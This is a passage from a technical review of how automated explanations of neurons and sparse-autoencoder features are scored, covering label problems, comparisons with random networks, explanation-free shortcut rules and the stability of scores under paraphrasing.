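The averages are far apart, but the AUCs of random explanations had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23, so a wrong explanation with an AUC near 0.7 is not unusual. Someone who tried many wrong explanations could expect some to score higher.

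In CLIP's embedding space, the generated images had an average cosine similarity to real ImageNet photos of the same class of 0.72 with the best prompt and 0.64 with "a painting of". Close-up prompts worked best for datasets of objects, and a plain "photo of" worked best for scenes. Output units fired slightly more on generated images than on real ones of the same class, though the difference was within one standard deviation. The choice of random seed hardly affected the results. Over ten seeds and six classes, the mean AUC was 0.998, and the lowest class, beer bottles, had 0.992.

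These checks make it unlikely that CoSy's scores come from unusual images or a favorable random seed. They are much weaker evidence that CoSy can detect slightly wrong explanations, because a random class name is usually very different from the correct one. A metric can reject "submarine" for a dog unit without being able to tell "dog" from "dachshund" or "animal". Also, all the units with a known correct explanation were output units.

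Kopf and colleagues then scored three explanation methods on hidden units of six networks. INVERT, which picks the label with the highest AUC, had average AUCs from 0.73 to 0.96. CLIP-Dissect had 0.78 to 0.95, and MILAN, which writes free descriptions, had 0.44 to 0.65. The researchers point out that INVERT has an advantage because it optimises the metric used to score it. MILAN may be at a disadvantage because it often produces phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw reliably, so a low score could come from the generator rather than the explanation. The researchers reply that an explanation should be understandable in the first place, which is a fair criticism of "similar patterns" but a less fair one of "white areas".

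### Ordinary images that contain the concept

CoSy takes its labels from the prompts, so the labels are incomplete. When the explanation is "dog", CoSy counts every real dog in the control set as a non-dog.

The mislabeling can be severe. Suppose a unit fires on every dog and on nothing else, so the explanation "dog" is perfect. If 5,000 of the 50,000 control images show dogs and the generator adds 50 more, only the 50 generated images out of those 5,050 have the label.

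| Metric | "Dog" with complete labels | "Dog" with labels from prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse AUC (ties count half) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.09 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.01 |

With these labels, F1 and correlation would lead us to reject a perfect explanation, while precision and inverse AUC hardly change. CoSy's results support this. When Kopf and colleagues removed the unit's true class from the control set, the AUCs of the true explanations stayed the same to two decimals, and MAD rose by only 2% to 12%.

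These metrics, however, can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. If the explanation is "dachshund", the generator makes 50 dachshunds, all of which activate the dog unit, and the 5,000 real dogs again count as negatives. The four counts (TP, FP, FN and TN) are the same as for "dog". Once the activations are binary, a better metric alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because the labels don't contain the information needed to do so.

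Explanations that are too broad can also go undetected, depending on which images the generator produces. For a dog unit, the explanation "animal" gets an inverse AUC of 0.55 if only a fifth of the generated images show dogs, but 0.85 if four fifths do. The same can happen with text, because a list of 20 typical examples from GPT-3.5 may leave out the unusual ones that don't activate the neuron.

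### Better labels, and who has used them

As a remedy, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest an F1 score that combines precision on generated inputs with recall on natural ones. This works because precision and recall need different labels. Generated images of the concept are enough to measure precision if they resemble real ones, and measuring recall only requires labeling the natural images that activate the unit. In the dog example, "dog" and "dachshund" would both have a precision of 1, but "dog" would have a recall of 1 and "dachshund" about 0.01 if 50 of the 5,000 dogs are dachshunds.

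For Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did the labelling. Human raters could do the same job for images at a modest cost.

Another suggestion is to ignore the prompts and have a separate model label every image, generated or not. This fills in the missing labels but adds the model's mistakes, which do the most harm when the concept is rare. Combining AUC with inverse AUC did well on complete labels but wouldn't help by itself when labels are missing. In the dog example, AUC would be close to 0.5 for both explanations because nearly all the active images lack the label.

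Recent studies have only partly adopted these ideas. Oikarinen and colleagues list SAND (Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) as measuring precision with generated images and something close to recall with human raters. These cover both halves of the first remedy, but they are listed as separate evaluations rather than one F1 score. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine explanations of vision neurons step by step, still reports CoSy's AUC against ordinary ImageNet or Places365 images, so its scores also fail to detect when an explanation is too narrow. *Beyond Top Activations* avoids the problem by having people label only natural images.

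*From Input to Output* changes the negatives instead. A language model writes the negative prompts too, so they don't include ordinary texts that happen to contain the concept. These prompts can also catch an explanation that is too narrow. If a feature fires on all cats and the explanation is "black cats", a negative prompt about a white cat will activate the feature and lower the score. This works only if the language model writes a prompt about white cats, just as Huang and colleagues had to think of replacing "minor" with "major".

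## Replacing trained networks or features with random ones

People usually want to conclude from a high-scoring explanation that the network learned what the explanation describes, and random networks can test that conclusion. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if explanations of its units score as well as explanations of trained units, a high score can't be evidence of learning. Adebayo and colleagues used the same argument against saliency maps that change little when a network's weights are randomised. For neuron explanations, researchers have randomised either the language model or the SAE that supplies the features.

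The right outcome is harder to predict for randomised networks than for the missing and extra labels tests. Those tests damage a correct explanation, so the score must fall. Randomising the weights creates new units with new activations, and an explainer model then writes new explanations for them, which could be accurate.

### SAEs on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the test on Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five variants of each model. The embeddings in the table are the vectors that represent the model's input tokens.

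| Variant | Embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | As trained | Random |
| Step-0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random vector each time a token occurs | As trained |

The two re-randomised variants use Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, which keeps the weights at their trained scale. The control instead gives a word a different vector every time it occurs, so no feature can respond to the word consistently, and explanations should do no better than guessing.

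Heap and colleagues trained a new SAE for each variant and layer, on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They covered every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1B model and every fourth layer of the 6.9B model. They sampled 100 random features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B explained these features and then scored the explanations by fuzzing, measured by AUC.

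On the 6.9B model, the scores of the trained and random variants overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The paper only plots these scores as curves, so it gives no single figure for how close they were. Repeating part of the experiment with SAEs trained on a billion tokens didn't change the pattern, and neither did varying the number of features.

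Heap and colleagues report relatively low scores for random versions of Pythia-70M and a narrower gap between trained and random versions of larger models, though they describe even the 70M curves as similar. This fits a 2023 result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are sparse, since most words are rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be.

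### What there is to explain in a random network

The overlap may mean that fuzzing is too crude to distinguish trained features from random ones. Alternatively, random networks may have features that are easy to explain, in which case the high scores are correct but are not evidence of learning.

The control favours the second reading. Scores fell to near chance once tokens lost their consistent vectors, so fuzzing does give low scores when there is nothing to explain. A random network still gives each token a fixed, though random, vector, so a feature can fire on one particular word. In the examples from Pythia-6.9B, features of random variants fired on "trainers", "papers" and "tasks".

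Heap and colleagues measured how common such features were with the entropy of each feature's activations over tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ · log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation across its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "papers" has zero entropy, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has three bits. Features of random models tended to have low entropy in every layer. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which is consistent with later layers responding to more abstract things.

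Entropy is more useful when combined with the explanation score. In random models, features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor explanations. Some features of the trained model fired on many tokens and still had good explanations. These are the best candidates for learned concepts, but an average over all features hides them. Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, since the control had high entropy but no meaning.

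Why an SAE finds such tidy features in a random network is less certain. Part of the answer may be that random layers preserve sparse structure in their input. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of features that are mostly zero, the columns of D are the features' directions, and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions are now the columns of WD, but z is the same, so an SAE can look for the same sparse features as before. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network with such a step, the output looked fairly sparse. Random layers may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it, and the paper does not establish which effect matters more in language models.

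The metric's definition also supports the second reading. A score s(a, c) depends only on activations and concept labels, neither of which contains information about how the network got its weights. If a random unit fires only on "papers", a good metric should give "the word 'papers'" a high score. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar point about saliency maps.

Fuzzing may still be partly at fault. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues also trained an SAE with only twice as many features as the layer had dimensions and only four features active at a time. It reconstructed the layer much worse than the standard SAE, yet the explanations of its features scored about the same. The explanations of random features weren't always right either. The explainer said that a feature that fired on "Stark", as in "Tony Stark" and "Starkville", represented people or entities with authority over something, when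 "the word fragment 'Stark'" would have been simpler and correct.

### Random features in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as trained and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each feature fires on an input. Its decoder gives each feature a direction and rebuilds the layer's activations as a sum of these directions, weighted by how strongly each feature fires. The usual measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average.

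They began with artificial data, where the correct features are known. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers, built from a dictionary of 3,200 random directions fᵢ:

x = Σᵢ bᵢ · cᵢ · fᵢ

bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. On average 20 features were active. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data.

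When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a direction close to the true one (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, explained variance was 0.71 for all four types, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

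Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. However, the experiment didn't score any explanations. TopK's success also shows that the outcome depends on the type of SAE, but on real activations TopK had no such advantage over its random baselines.

For the tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared them with three baselines:

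- **Frozen Decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen Encoder:** each feature responds to a fixed random combination of the layer's activations. Only its threshold and its direction are learned.

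The soft version came from observing that, after 5% of its training steps, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of training, while most of its directions had barely moved.

GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features per SAE from the texts that activated each feature most. In a form of detection scoring, it then used each explanation to predict which of 100 other texts activated the feature, as half of them did. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

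Two further tests don't use explanations. Sparse probing picks the feature whose activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it alone predicts the concept. RAVEL, a causal editing test, transfers feature values from one word to another. If values from "Tokyo" replace those of "Paris", the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves other facts.

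The paper's headline is that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These are the detailed results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
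| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and no baseline matches the trained SAE on both sparse probing and causal editing. The Frozen Decoder comes close on probing but falls far behind on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but does worse on probing. The Frozen Decoder's directions in this table also aren't purely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations.

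In the comparisons with this level of detail, 30 for each metric, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the remaining comparisons are only weak evidence that the SAEs perform equally well.

Some of the close results on causal editing also arise because the trained SAE did barely better than no edit at all. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for the target fact and 1 for leaving other facts alone, which averages 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and its baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509.

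### How random the baselines are

An explanation score depends on when a feature fires, which only the encoder determines. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn firing patterns that are easy to explain. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, almost the same as the trained SAE's 0.90, but its firing patterns were still learned.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a more extreme case by shuffling the decoder's directions among the features. Neither the interpretability score nor sparse probing detected the damage. This is expected, because both use only the features' activations, which shuffling the decoder doesn't change.

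The interpretability score did fall for the Frozen Encoder, which is the relevant baseline for neuron explanations. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the average for the trained SAE was 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that even 30% is a lot for features with random firing patterns. That is a fair point, but the metric still separated learned patterns from random ones quite well on average.

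The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has a chance of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any of the decoder's directions. This rules out a close match, but not a partial one. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.1.

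Tightening it shows how much this freedom matters. The last row is the Frozen Decoder with the same kind of random start as the soft-frozen versions:

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

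Sparse probing hardly changes, as expected, because it ignores the decoder. Causal editing uses the decoder, and its score drops sharply when the directions can't move at all. Causal editing is therefore sensitive to random directions, so the match at 0.80 probably reflects what the SAE could still learn.

Chanin also tested a fully random SAE, with its threshold adjusted to give it the same number of active features as a trained one. It scored well below the trained SAE on all six benchmarks in the audit, including interpretability, but still reached 0.744 on sparse probing. A plausible reason, given by Korznikov and colleagues, is that among tens of thousands of features some will match a concept by chance.

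Noise makes small gaps between scores hard to interpret. When Chanin repeated a standard interpretability test on one SAE with five random seeds, the scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. He calculated that two single runs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues scored each SAE once, probably with more noise because they used fewer features, so their gap of 0.03 may or may not be real.

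Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than of SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data and compare the SAE with them on each metric separately. For explanation scores, the relevant comparison is with the Frozen Encoder.

### Tests that separate trained from random models

*SAEBench* (2025), the suite of SAE tests that Chanin audited, includes a follow-up to the experiment by Heap and colleagues that compares SAEs on layer 10 of the trained Pythia-1B with SAEs on the same model before training. The interpretability score was only slightly higher for the trained model, which agrees with the original finding, but sparse probing clearly separated the two. Classifiers trained directly on the layer's activations, without an SAE, reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained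 one, so most of the information these classifiers needed was present before training.

Two other tests in the suite, which switch off selected features and measure the effect on classifiers, gave conflicting results. The trained model scored higher on spurious correlation removal, which checks whether switching off features makes a deliberately biased classifier less biased. The untrained model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether doing so damages one classifier without affecting the others.

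A test can therefore separate trained from random models but rank them in the wrong order. Chanin found a related problem by testing SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as training went on. The spurious correlation removal score also fell at a standard setting on two of four SAEs, so its correct result on Pythia-1B isn't strong evidence that the metric is reliable.

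### A p-value from random networks

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random models mainly by looking at their curves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In interpretability, a random network serves as the equivalent control.

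The test starts with a family of null models, which are networks that lack whatever the researcher claims to have found. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the real network to get a score T_obs, then repeats it on B null models to get the scores T₁, …, T_B. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores that are at least T_obs) / (B + 1)

Suppose the explanations of a trained model's features have an average fuzzing score of 0.78. A researcher randomises the model 20 times, trains and explains a new SAE each time, and gets 19 averages between 0.71 and 0.77 and one of 0.79. One of these 20 null scores is at least 0.78, so p = (1 + 1) / 21 ≈ 0.095, which is above the usual limit of 0.05 even though 0.78 is far better than guessing. If all 20 null scores had been lower than 0.78, p would have been 1/21, or about 0.048.

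The extra 1 counts the real network. If the real network were no different from the null models, it would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first would be 1 in 21. For the same reason, a comparison with a single random network cannot give a p-value below one half, however large the gap.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to linear probes, with 100 random networks in each case. Probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random versions of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions.

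The third example used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. With 100 null models, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01, so the size of such a gap needs to be reported too.

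These examples make the second reading of Heap and colleagues' result more precise. Much of what a probe or an explanation picks up is already in the input, and random layers preserve it. A comparison with guessing therefore can't measure how much the trained network adds, which is the quantity of interest.

The choice of null models determines what the p-value means. If they keep the trained embeddings, a low p-value suggests that the later layers add something, but if the embeddings are random too, the difference could come from the embeddings alone. Comparing against a partly trained network can show what the rest of the training added. Randomly rotating the layer's activations takes little compute and makes sense for single neurons, because it replaces them with arbitrary directions. It would be a poor choice for an SAE newly trained on the rotated activations, which could find the same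 features in their rotated positions.

The result also depends on the score used in the formula. A large Pythia model might well fail the test with the average fuzzing score. It would probably pass with the share of features that combine high entropy and a good explanation, since Heap and colleagues saw such features mainly in the trained model. A researcher has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because trying several can produce low p-values by chance.

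Computing time is the main practical obstacle. Testing a probe on a random network takes little computing, but testing SAE features requires training a new SAE for every null model. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor per SAE. At that rate, 20 null models would take about ten days for a single layer, not counting the time to explain and score the features.

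A low p-value also doesn't show that an explanation is the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network in which two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" both predict the network's behaviour perfectly, so comparing their scores with those of random networks gives no reason to prefer one. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, but the explanation based on B alone predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead also makes the output 1, but the explanation based on A alone predicts 0.

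## Scores obtained without reading the explanation

Comparisons with random networks test how much of a score comes from training. A simpler control leaves out the explanation and tests whether the score depends on it. In a preprint from October 2026, Chen looks for explanation-free rules, which answer a metric's questions using only how the pipeline built the test items. Such a rule can use token positions, the marks on tokens and the sequence each token belongs to, but not the explanation or the words of the text. If it does as well as the scorer, the score isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

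### Marks on the centre token

Neuronpedia is a public website that displays SAE features with their explanations and stores past scoring runs. Chen picked 500 random features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and took the 1,001 fuzzing runs stored for them, all but one by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has twenty passages that activate the feature and five that don't.

To make an activating example, the pipeline finds the token where the feature fires most strongly and cuts a window of 17 tokens around it. The peak is therefore on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of these examples. The pipeline then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the peak, so it nearly always marks the centre token.

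A non-activating example has no peak, so a random sampler chooses which tokens to mark. The sampler restarts from the same seed each time, so it marks the same positions in all of a feature's non-activating examples and almost never marks the centre.

Chen's rule outputs "yes" if the ninth token is marked. A second rule only counts the marks and outputs "yes" if the count differs from the count on the negatives.

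| Rule or scorer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Centre token is marked | 0.979 |
| Number of marks | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.812 |
| All stored scorers | 0.838 |

The centre rule beat Gemini on 312 runs and lost on 59. It beat Llama on 437 and lost on 23. Counting marks works because negatives have more of them, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in positives. The pipeline sets the number of marks in negatives from all the tokens on which the feature is active in the positives, including those where the activation is too weak to be marked.

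The figure of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia stores the texts, activations and verdicts but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring program's code and had to infer which version had run. An error in the reconstruction would change only the positions of the marks on negatives. If those positions are random, the centre rule scores 0.880, still above the scorers' 0.838, but it beats them in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The counting rule is stronger evidence because it doesn't use positions.

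### What the marks alone can give away

The best possible score for a rule that uses only the marks has a simple upper bound. Let P₊(m) be the share of positives with a certain pattern of marks m, and P₋(m) the share of negatives with it. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two distributions are:

TV = ½ · Σₘ |P₊(m) − P₋(m)|

It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For every rule that uses only the marks,

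balanced accuracy ≤ ½ · (1 + TV)

The best rule reaches this bound by answering "yes" whenever a pattern is more common among positives than negatives.

Suppose a rule can use only the number of marks, which has this distribution:

| Number of marks | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| 4 | 20% | 100% | 80 points |

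The differences add up to 1.6, so TV is 0.8 and the bound is 0.9. The rule "yes, unless there are four marks" is right on 80% of the positives and all the negatives, which averages to 0.9.

The same formula explains why random positions lower the centre rule's score to 0.880. For a cue that is either present or absent, TV is the difference between its rates in the two groups. A negative with 3.6 random marks on 17 tokens has its centre marked about 21% of the time. If about 97% of the positives have their centre marked, the score is ½ · (1 + 0.97 − 0.21) = 0.88.

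When positives and negatives have the same distribution of marks, TV is zero and every such rule scores exactly 0.5. A pipeline could achieve this by copying the marks of a random positive onto each negative, using windows of equal length. Chen derived this fix but didn't build or score any items with it.

Other pipelines have different cues. Newer Neuronpedia runs for 12 features of Gemma 2 2B use longer windows in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. But the negatives still have more marks, and the counting rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's open-source scoring code, marks the same position in every negative. Only 4.3% of positives have a mark there, so answering "yes" unless that token is marked scores 0.978. SAEBench also centres its windows but shows them without marks,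 so these rules cannot be applied.

Chen also noticed that delphi resets its seed between choosing examples for the explainer and choosing examples for the test. As a result, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature.

### The order of OpenAI's sequences

Simulation scoring doesn't mark any tokens, but a predictor can still score well without the explanation by using the position of the peak activation. On Neuronpedia's windows, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

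The order of sequences in OpenAI's top-and-random test sets is another kind of cue, because the files list each neuron's five top-activating sequences first. Chen tried a rule that predicts 1 on every token of the first five sequences and 0 on the rest. Across 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the rule had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, and it scored higher than the simulations on 287 of them.

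GPT-4 never saw the order of the sequences, so it can't have used this cue. Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data, so the rule's score is somewhat optimistic. Still, a prediction that gives every token in a sequence the same value scored higher than GPT-4.

Splitting the correlation into two parts shows how this is possible:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the true activations between sequences, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. r_w measures how well the predictions follow the activations within sequences, and r_b measures how well the predicted sequence averages follow the true ones. If a prediction is constant within each sequence, η̂ is 1 and the first term disappears, so the score is at most η. In OpenAI's data η averages 0.288. Predicting only the true average activation of each sequence would therefore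 score much higher than GPT-4's simulator.

### Shuffled explanations and natural windows

In Chen's main control, the scorer receives an explanation of a different feature. If the score stays high, it must come from something other than the explanation.

This control works best on data without the position cue, so Chen built new windows from ordinary web text. Each of 49 features had five windows of 64 tokens around activating tokens, with the peak at a random position, and five random windows. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It rated every token on a ten-level scale.

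| Prediction on the natural windows | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, correct explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Centre token | 0.003 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature | 0.171 |
| True average of each sequence | 0.166 |

The last two rows are strict comparisons because they use the true activations, which no scorer has. Jev beat both. About 0.285 of its 0.331 score comes from the within-sequence term, so the score mostly reflects picking out the right tokens. Llama clearly used the explanations as well, but it beat the best position for each feature on only 25 of the 49 features.

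On OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4 0.160. Most of this lead, 0.027 of 0.037, comes from the between-sequence term. The lead disappeared with rank correlation, where Jev scored 0.074 and GPT-4 0.083.

Chen had earlier tried to remove the position cue by joining four stored snippets into one longer passage, but this only moved the peaks to the centres of the four pieces. A rule that used those centres scored 0.496, and Jev scored 0.476.

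Activations recomputed for new windows can be wrong unless each window begins with a special start marker. GPT-2 gives the first token of any text an extreme internal value, and without the marker, the SAE converts this value into falsely high activations. Chen's activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's without the marker and 0.978 with it.

### Did the scorers use the cues?

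A cue in the data does no harm if the scorers don't use it. The best evidence comes from items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, but the first 50 features in Neuronpedia's list provided only 16 such items per scorer. The three language models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 positives with an unmarked centre, and each rejected all five negatives with a marked centre. These results show no sign that the models used the cue, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

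The scorers tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. This could be because they used the number of marks, or because sharply firing features are easier to score by any method.

A model trained on such data learns shortcuts. Chen trained a small text encoder on the stored snippets to predict where features fire, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same encoder trained without explanations scored 0.438, which is 83% of that score. The version trained with explanations fell to 0.193 on the natural windows.

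Chen also tested whether the position cue changes which features look most interpretable. Before the analysis, Chen decided to call the cue harmful if Jev's scores on stored snippets correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on natural windows. The rank correlations were 0.51 with the centre rule and 0.73 with the natural windows, so the test did not show harm.

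However, the test may miss moderate distortions. On artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it detected harm only when the centre rule's weight was at least 0.6.

The cue may still affect the level of the scores. Jev averaged 0.478 on the stored snippets and 0.331 on the natural windows, where 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The natural windows are also longer and contain a larger share of non-activating text, so the cue may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the same features and explanations can get different average scores from different pipelines.

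### The author and the commercial scorer

Chen, the preprint's only author, plans to release the code when the preprint is published, so other researchers can't yet rerun the exact analysis. Outsiders also can't inspect Jev, because TypeSafe hasn't disclosed its architecture or training data. Jev isn't fully deterministic. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of studies that use Jev, reports that 4 of 510 labels changed when researchers repeated an identical run. When Chen rescored identical inputs, over 90% of the token values changed at least slightly, but the correlation between the two sets was at least 0.995.

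The preprint presents Jev favourably, so a tie between Chen and TypeSafe would matter. Chen declares no affiliation with the company and no funding from it, and two other sources don't contradict this. Chen's personal web page, *Basic Info*, lists a current job as chief technology officer of Dimension Gate, which develops AI agents, and an earlier job at TikTok. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) names TypeSafe's three founders, and Chen isn't one of them.

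The results for the rules that don't read the explanation don't depend on Jev, because Chen computed them from stored data and compared them with other companies' models. The claim that a scorer can do well on clean data does depend on Jev, as does the test of harm. Results from Llama 3.1 8B partly support the claim about clean data. Two small open models of the same type as Jev, tested only on OpenAI's neurons, did no better with correct explanations than with shuffled ones.

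### Changing the wording, the texts and the explainer

A scoring rule that ignores the explanation gives the same score however the explanation is worded, so it would pass any test of stability under paraphrasing. Stability therefore can't show that a scorer uses the explanation, but scores still need to be stable to be comparable across papers.

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured stability on about 250 SAE features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They varied one part of the pipeline at a time:

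- **Corpus:** the Pile (a mixed collection of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of 10 texts from the 100 that activate the feature most.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original explanation and three rewordings, scored on the same texts.

Changing the corpus or the draw changed the explanation as well as the texts, because the explainer wrote a new explanation each time.

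They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

σ²_between is the variance of the features' lasting scores, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's scores across conditions. If the first is 0.09 and the second 0.01, the ICC is 0.9. If they are the other way round, it is 0.1. An estimate can be slightly negative when one feature's scores differ as much as the scores of different features.

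In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus. Purity measures whether the concept appears in the texts that activate a feature most strongly. The purity score is the area under the precision-recall curve (average precision) when texts are ranked by how strongly they activate the feature.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
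| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

### Why fuzzing fails under paraphrasing

Fuzzing's low ICC across paraphrases may result from scores near chance. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to the surface wording of an explanation instead of its meaning, but their mean fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 across the paraphrase conditions, where 0.5 is guessing. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, the features hardly differ from one another, and even a small change in scores gives a low ICC.

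The published spreads and ICCs give rough estimates of both parts for Pythia, as standard deviations:

| Metric | Lasting difference between features | Change from paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Detection | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fuzzing | 0.05 | 0.08 |

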